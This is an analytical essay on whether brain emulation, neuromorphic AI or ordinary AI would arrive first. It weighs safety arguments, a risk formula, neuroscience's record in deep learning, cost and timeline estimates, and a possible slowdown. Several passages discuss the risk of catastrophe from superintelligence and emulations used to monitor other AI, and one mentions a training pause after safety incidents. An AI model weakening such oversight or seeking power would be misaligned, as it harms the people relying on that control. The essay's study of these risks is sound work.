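Emulations could start an intelligence explosion only if no other kind of AI had started one first. Neuromorphic AI might start one first if people trying to copy the brain found principles that AI developers could use immediately. Ordinary AI, such as today's language models, might also do so. Developers improve it mostly with more computing power, more data and better training methods, and neuroscience has contributed little to its recent progress. Most forecasts put ordinary AI well ahead of emulation. Brain research would matter more if ordinary AI stalled or governments slowed it down.

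### Partial knowledge of the brain

To emulate a brain, researchers need working rules for every type of neuron, synapse and modulator that affects behaviour, whereas an AI developer can take one useful idea from the brain and ignore the rest. Suppose an emulation requires solutions to ten independent problems, and researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving any given one. On average, they will solve the first after about a year and a half and the last after about 28 years. If only one of the ten is useful for AI, they will solve it after 10 years on average, and there is only about a one in ten chance that it will be the last they solve.

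AI developers would probably gain most from knowing how the brain learns so much from so little experience, but this may be among the hardest problems to solve. Such learning depends on plasticity, for which researchers still lack reliable rules. If researchers worked out those rules last, neuromorphic AI might arrive only shortly before emulation.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a push towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported a similar worry from a workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI not copied from a brain came first. They still advised against speeding up emulation research, mainly because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Salamon and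 Muehlhauser presented this as the group's best guess at the time and acknowledged flaws in how they had collected opinions.

One reader of the workshop report doubted that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation. He argued that people could not work out how to build a mind just from a good model of a neuron, any more than they could from a transistor. Another reader replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain provides one example of how to connect them, and that researchers could copy its simpler parts first.

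The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls emulation research net harmful develops the argument furthest. It uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Its author considers several ways to reach a full emulation without giving AI developers such a thing, and rejects each of them:

- **Filling the gaps with machine learning.** The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift as its artificial learning rules took over. It would be more capable but less human.
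- **Copying without understanding.** A project that could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, which AI developers might then train.
- **Leaving out learning.** An emulation that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist.
- **Keeping the work secret.** The project would have to run for years without its staff or ideas leaking.

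The objection to copying is the weakest. A piece of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain might do nothing useful. The essay also acknowledges that connectomics could be an exception, because a wiring map doesn't show how the brain learns. But the essay is right that someone would try to use the results. It cites Flourish, a company that has apparently raised $500 million, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data to find the brain's "core algorithm".

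### Whether emulations would be safer than other AI

Supporters of emulation often argue that a copied person would keep human values, whereas developers of other AI have to instil them. Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, says that an upload would be aligned with its owner's values and moral intuitions. But he also says that one purpose of emulation is to discover the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented, which is the spillover the critics fear.

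The idea was popular among people who worried about AI. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. She suggests that psychologists could help choose whom to emulate, and that many fast copies could monitor later, less human AI. The 2009 poll doesn't contradict the advice from 2011, because emulation could be safer if it arrived first, yet research on it could still be harmful if something else is likely to arrive instead.

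Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and emulations. He expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more similar to the human brain. Neuromorphic AI would be the least safe, since it would be as messy as a brain and hard to align but would lack human compassion. Emulations would be the safest, because a close enough copy of a brain would include that compassion. He therefore favours speeding up emulation, but only in ways that help it more than they help neuromorphic AI.

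His candidate is tiny probes that record inside living brains, which he thinks emulation requires. But he also says that neuromorphic AI mainly needs computer hardware and neuroscience, and the probes would advance neuroscience too. So they could speed up both technologies and still leave neuromorphic AI ahead.

Bostrom is less confident that emulations would be safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives his replies to the usual arguments that they would be. An emulation might have to be more accurate to preserve someone's values than to do useful work. People often behave badly, so human values may not be a good model anyway. Psychologists know a lot about ordinary people, but they would know much less about a modified emulation.

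Employers might quickly start modifying emulations. The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* suggests that an employer would want emulations that concentrated better, connected directly to other software and had no claim to rights, and would alter them until they were no longer copies of anyone. Making an emulation more intelligent looks hard, but making it more obedient or cheaper to run might be easier.

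Bostrom also points out that emulation would not remove the risk from other AI, because someone would probably build more powerful AI later. He calls this the second transition. A simple formula shows how the risks combine. A push for emulation lowers the total risk of disaster if

p × [e + (1 − e) × a] + (1 − p) × n < b

where

- p is the chance that the push produces emulations rather than neuromorphic AI;
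- e is the risk from the emulations themselves;
- a is the risk from later AI, if emulations help to build it;
- n is the risk from neuromorphic AI;
- b is the risk from ordinary AI if nobody pushes for emulation.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. With illustrative values of 5% for e, 10% for a, 30% for n and 20% for b, the push reduces the risk only if p is above about 65%. If neuromorphic AI were no more dangerous than ordinary AI, the push would reduce the risk with any chance of success. The formula leaves out the possibility that ordinary AI arrives before both emulation and neuromorphic AI, which is the most likely outcome on current forecasts.

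### Neuroscience's record in AI

The 2026 memo that estimates how many chips an emulation would need also sorts 20 important ideas in deep learning by how much each drew on neuroscience.

| Debt to neuroscience | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Strong | Artificial neural networks; convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image |
| Weak | Temporal-difference learning; recurrent networks; experience replay; rectified linear units; attention |
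| None | Backpropagation; LSTMs; dropout; word embeddings; generative adversarial networks; the Adam optimiser; batch normalisation; residual connections; transformers; mixture of experts; scaling laws; diffusion models; learning from human feedback |

Eleven of the 13 ideas from 2011 or later have no link to neuroscience, and the other two have only a weak one. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are among the 11.

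Some of these judgements are debatable. In 2017 Demis Hassabis and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave neuroscience more credit, including for experience replay, in which a program learns repeatedly from stored experiences. The hippocampus seems to do something similar during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had described the method for AI by 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Similarly, in 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, which trains a program on the errors in its own predictions of reward. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues did not report until 1997 that dopamine neurons appear to signal such errors.

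A count of ideas also doesn't show how important some of them are. The artificial neuron shaped the whole field, and without it most of the other ideas would have had nothing to improve. Borrowing it from biology took only a crude idea of how a neuron works. This supports the spillover argument, but a single case from the 1940s is weak evidence of what more detailed brain data would add now.

MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, is a more direct test. Its name stands for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, and IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded it partly to find better algorithms for machine learning. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded how the visual cortex of mice responded to images, then trained an image classifier to group the images in a similar way. This made the classifier more accurate on noisy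 images, but the improvement came from recordings of activity, not from the wiring map.

Fly and worm brains have inspired a few small systems. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha based a method of searching for similar items on the fly's circuit for smell, and it beat a standard method on several datasets. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues kept a car in its lane with a control network of 19 neurons, loosely modelled on the worm's nervous system. Both groups borrowed a general pattern of wiring and didn't need a complete connectome. There is no public evidence that a connectome has improved any leading AI system.

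### How much $100 million would speed up AI

The memo also estimates how far $100 million of emulation research would bring forward advanced AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The gain is then

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The memo's lowest and highest assumptions give a gain of between 0.2 and 4 days. The arithmetic is right, but the memo labels the result as days "per year of AI timeline" when it should be the total. A longer wait for advanced AI makes the $100 million a smaller share of all neuroscience spending, but it increases total progress by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

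The figures for neuroscience spending are unreliable, since the memo gives $0.5 billion a year in one place, $1 billion to $2 billion in another and $2 billion to $4 billion in a third. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the whole range gives between 0.3 and 2.2 days.

Its argument for the 3% is more doubtful. One reason it gives is that AI companies would spend far more on neuroscience if the field were more useful to them. But neuroscientists publish most of their results, so a company might rely on neuroscience and still spend nothing on it.

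The calculation also assumes that a dollar for emulation is worth the same to AI as a dollar for any other relevant neuroscience. The memo does consider a sudden breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years. This is the basis for its highest estimate, but it still credits emulation research only in proportion to its budget. If a well-chosen $100 million project raised the chance of such a discovery by one percentage point, the expected gain would be

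0.01 × 5 years ≈ 18 days.

Even then, the project would have a 99% chance of not changing when advanced AI arrives, so the memo is probably right that a project of this size would hardly affect the date.

The same method implies that $1 billion would bring AI forward by about eight days, but a full programme to emulate a human brain might cost tens of billions. Spending on that scale would transform neuroscience, so past averages would no longer be a guide. The memo's calculation doesn't refute the Effective Altruism Forum essay, which is mainly about programmes that get close to succeeding.

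### Ordinary AI in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a system's 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

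AI systems are also taking over parts of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rest on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders should treat them with care. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

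Forecasts for human-level AI differ by decades:

- The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.
- In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records.

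The institute's dates are late partly because its definition requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

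Even these cautious experts expect AI sooner than most forecasters expect emulation. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075. On Metaculus, the median forecast for emulation is 41 years later than the median for general AI. Emulation could come first if Schons's date for it, in the late 2040s, is right and AI takes as long as the institute's median expert expects.

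Ordinary AI could also stall. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, developers might turn to the brain for what is missing, such as a way to keep learning from a few examples, and neuromorphic AI could then come first. Today's faster progress is evidence against a stall but doesn't rule one out.

### Building an emulation with advanced AI

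If AI that exceeds human researchers comes first, it might help people build emulations by tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing better simulation software. The memo nevertheless estimates that the first human emulation would take at least six months with extreme luck, and more likely over a year. The main steps must be done in sequence, and each depends on living cells or chemistry.

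| Step | What limits its speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how human neurons change as they learn | Neurons grown in a dish have to mature | 1 to 3 months before the first results |
| Scan mice, build models and compare them with living mice | Each failed model may require new tissue | Several months, with two months per attempt |
| Scan a human brain | Gels have to set, swell and take up stain | Several weeks at the very least, or a year with 16,000 microscopes |

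AI could choose better experiments, but each experiment would still destroy the neurons it measured, so researchers would see them at only one moment. At $30 to $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost about $100 million. Nobody knows whether a million would be enough, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Simulating the molecules in a synapse would avoid the wait for neurons and show every moment of the process. With present methods, simulating one spine (the tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse) for minutes or hours would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. AI could help most here, since better algorithms might cut the cost by orders of magnitude.

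Scanning a human brain in a month instead of a year would take about 192,000 microscopes, but factories now make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that technicians would first cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. It gives the width of each cube after 16-fold expansion as 16 centimetres, but the correct figure is 1.6 centimetres. The gel being processed at any time would therefore fill about 27 litres, not 27 cubic metres, which reduces the laboratory space needed but not the time the chemistry takes.

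Cutting the brain into cubes creates a worse problem, which the memo mentions only briefly. Software would have to match the axons across every one of the about 3.6 million cut faces where the cubes meet. If the matching failed, or if the scan had missed an important molecule, the team would need another brain and perhaps another year.

Testing would also take time, because an emulation that talks sensibly for an hour might still learn badly over months, and the quickest way to find out is to run it for that long. Six months is therefore better read as a minimum than as a forecast. A year or two seems possible if AI has already solved the biology, but several failed attempts could easily stretch that to a decade.

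By then, few employers would need emulations for their intelligence. The memo estimates that one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips. Storing every synapse of one emulation might take 40,000 to 100,000 chips, which could instead run 2,500 to 12,500 copies of such a model. People might still want emulations to survive death or to study human values. The Foresight Institute argues that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in ways that help align AI. The memo replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and that researchers can question people without killing them.

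### A deliberate slowdown

Emulation would have a better chance of coming first if governments or companies held ordinary AI back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after safety incidents, and that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. None of this is close to a ban lasting decades.

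The effect would depend on when the slowdown began. Suppose that it had the same chance of collapsing every year and lasted m years on average. The chance that it would survive the T years needed to build an emulation is

e^(−T/m)

where e is about 2.718. If the slowdown began now, without AI that could do most of the research, even Schons's optimistic schedule would need about 20 years. A slowdown that lasted five years on average would have only a 2% chance of surviving that long. If it began after AI had become good enough to finish an emulation in 18 months, and the rules allowed its use for that purpose, the chance would be 74%.

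The second case requires governments to stop AI development just after it has produced extremely capable systems, and then to let those systems work on brains. The memo puts the chance of a world where such a moratorium holds and emulations are useful at about 1%, which is a guess. It also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research now would bring the first emulation forward by only 0.3 months. If building one took 12 months, that head start would raise the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapsed by at most

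0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

A slowdown could also make neuromorphic AI more likely. If governments limited the computing power used to train models, developers would have a stronger reason to look for methods that need less, and the human brain, which learns on about 20 watts, would be an obvious source. Rules that favour emulation over neuromorphic AI would have to cover algorithms taken from brains as well as large training runs. These would be hard to enforce because a single published paper can spread an algorithm.
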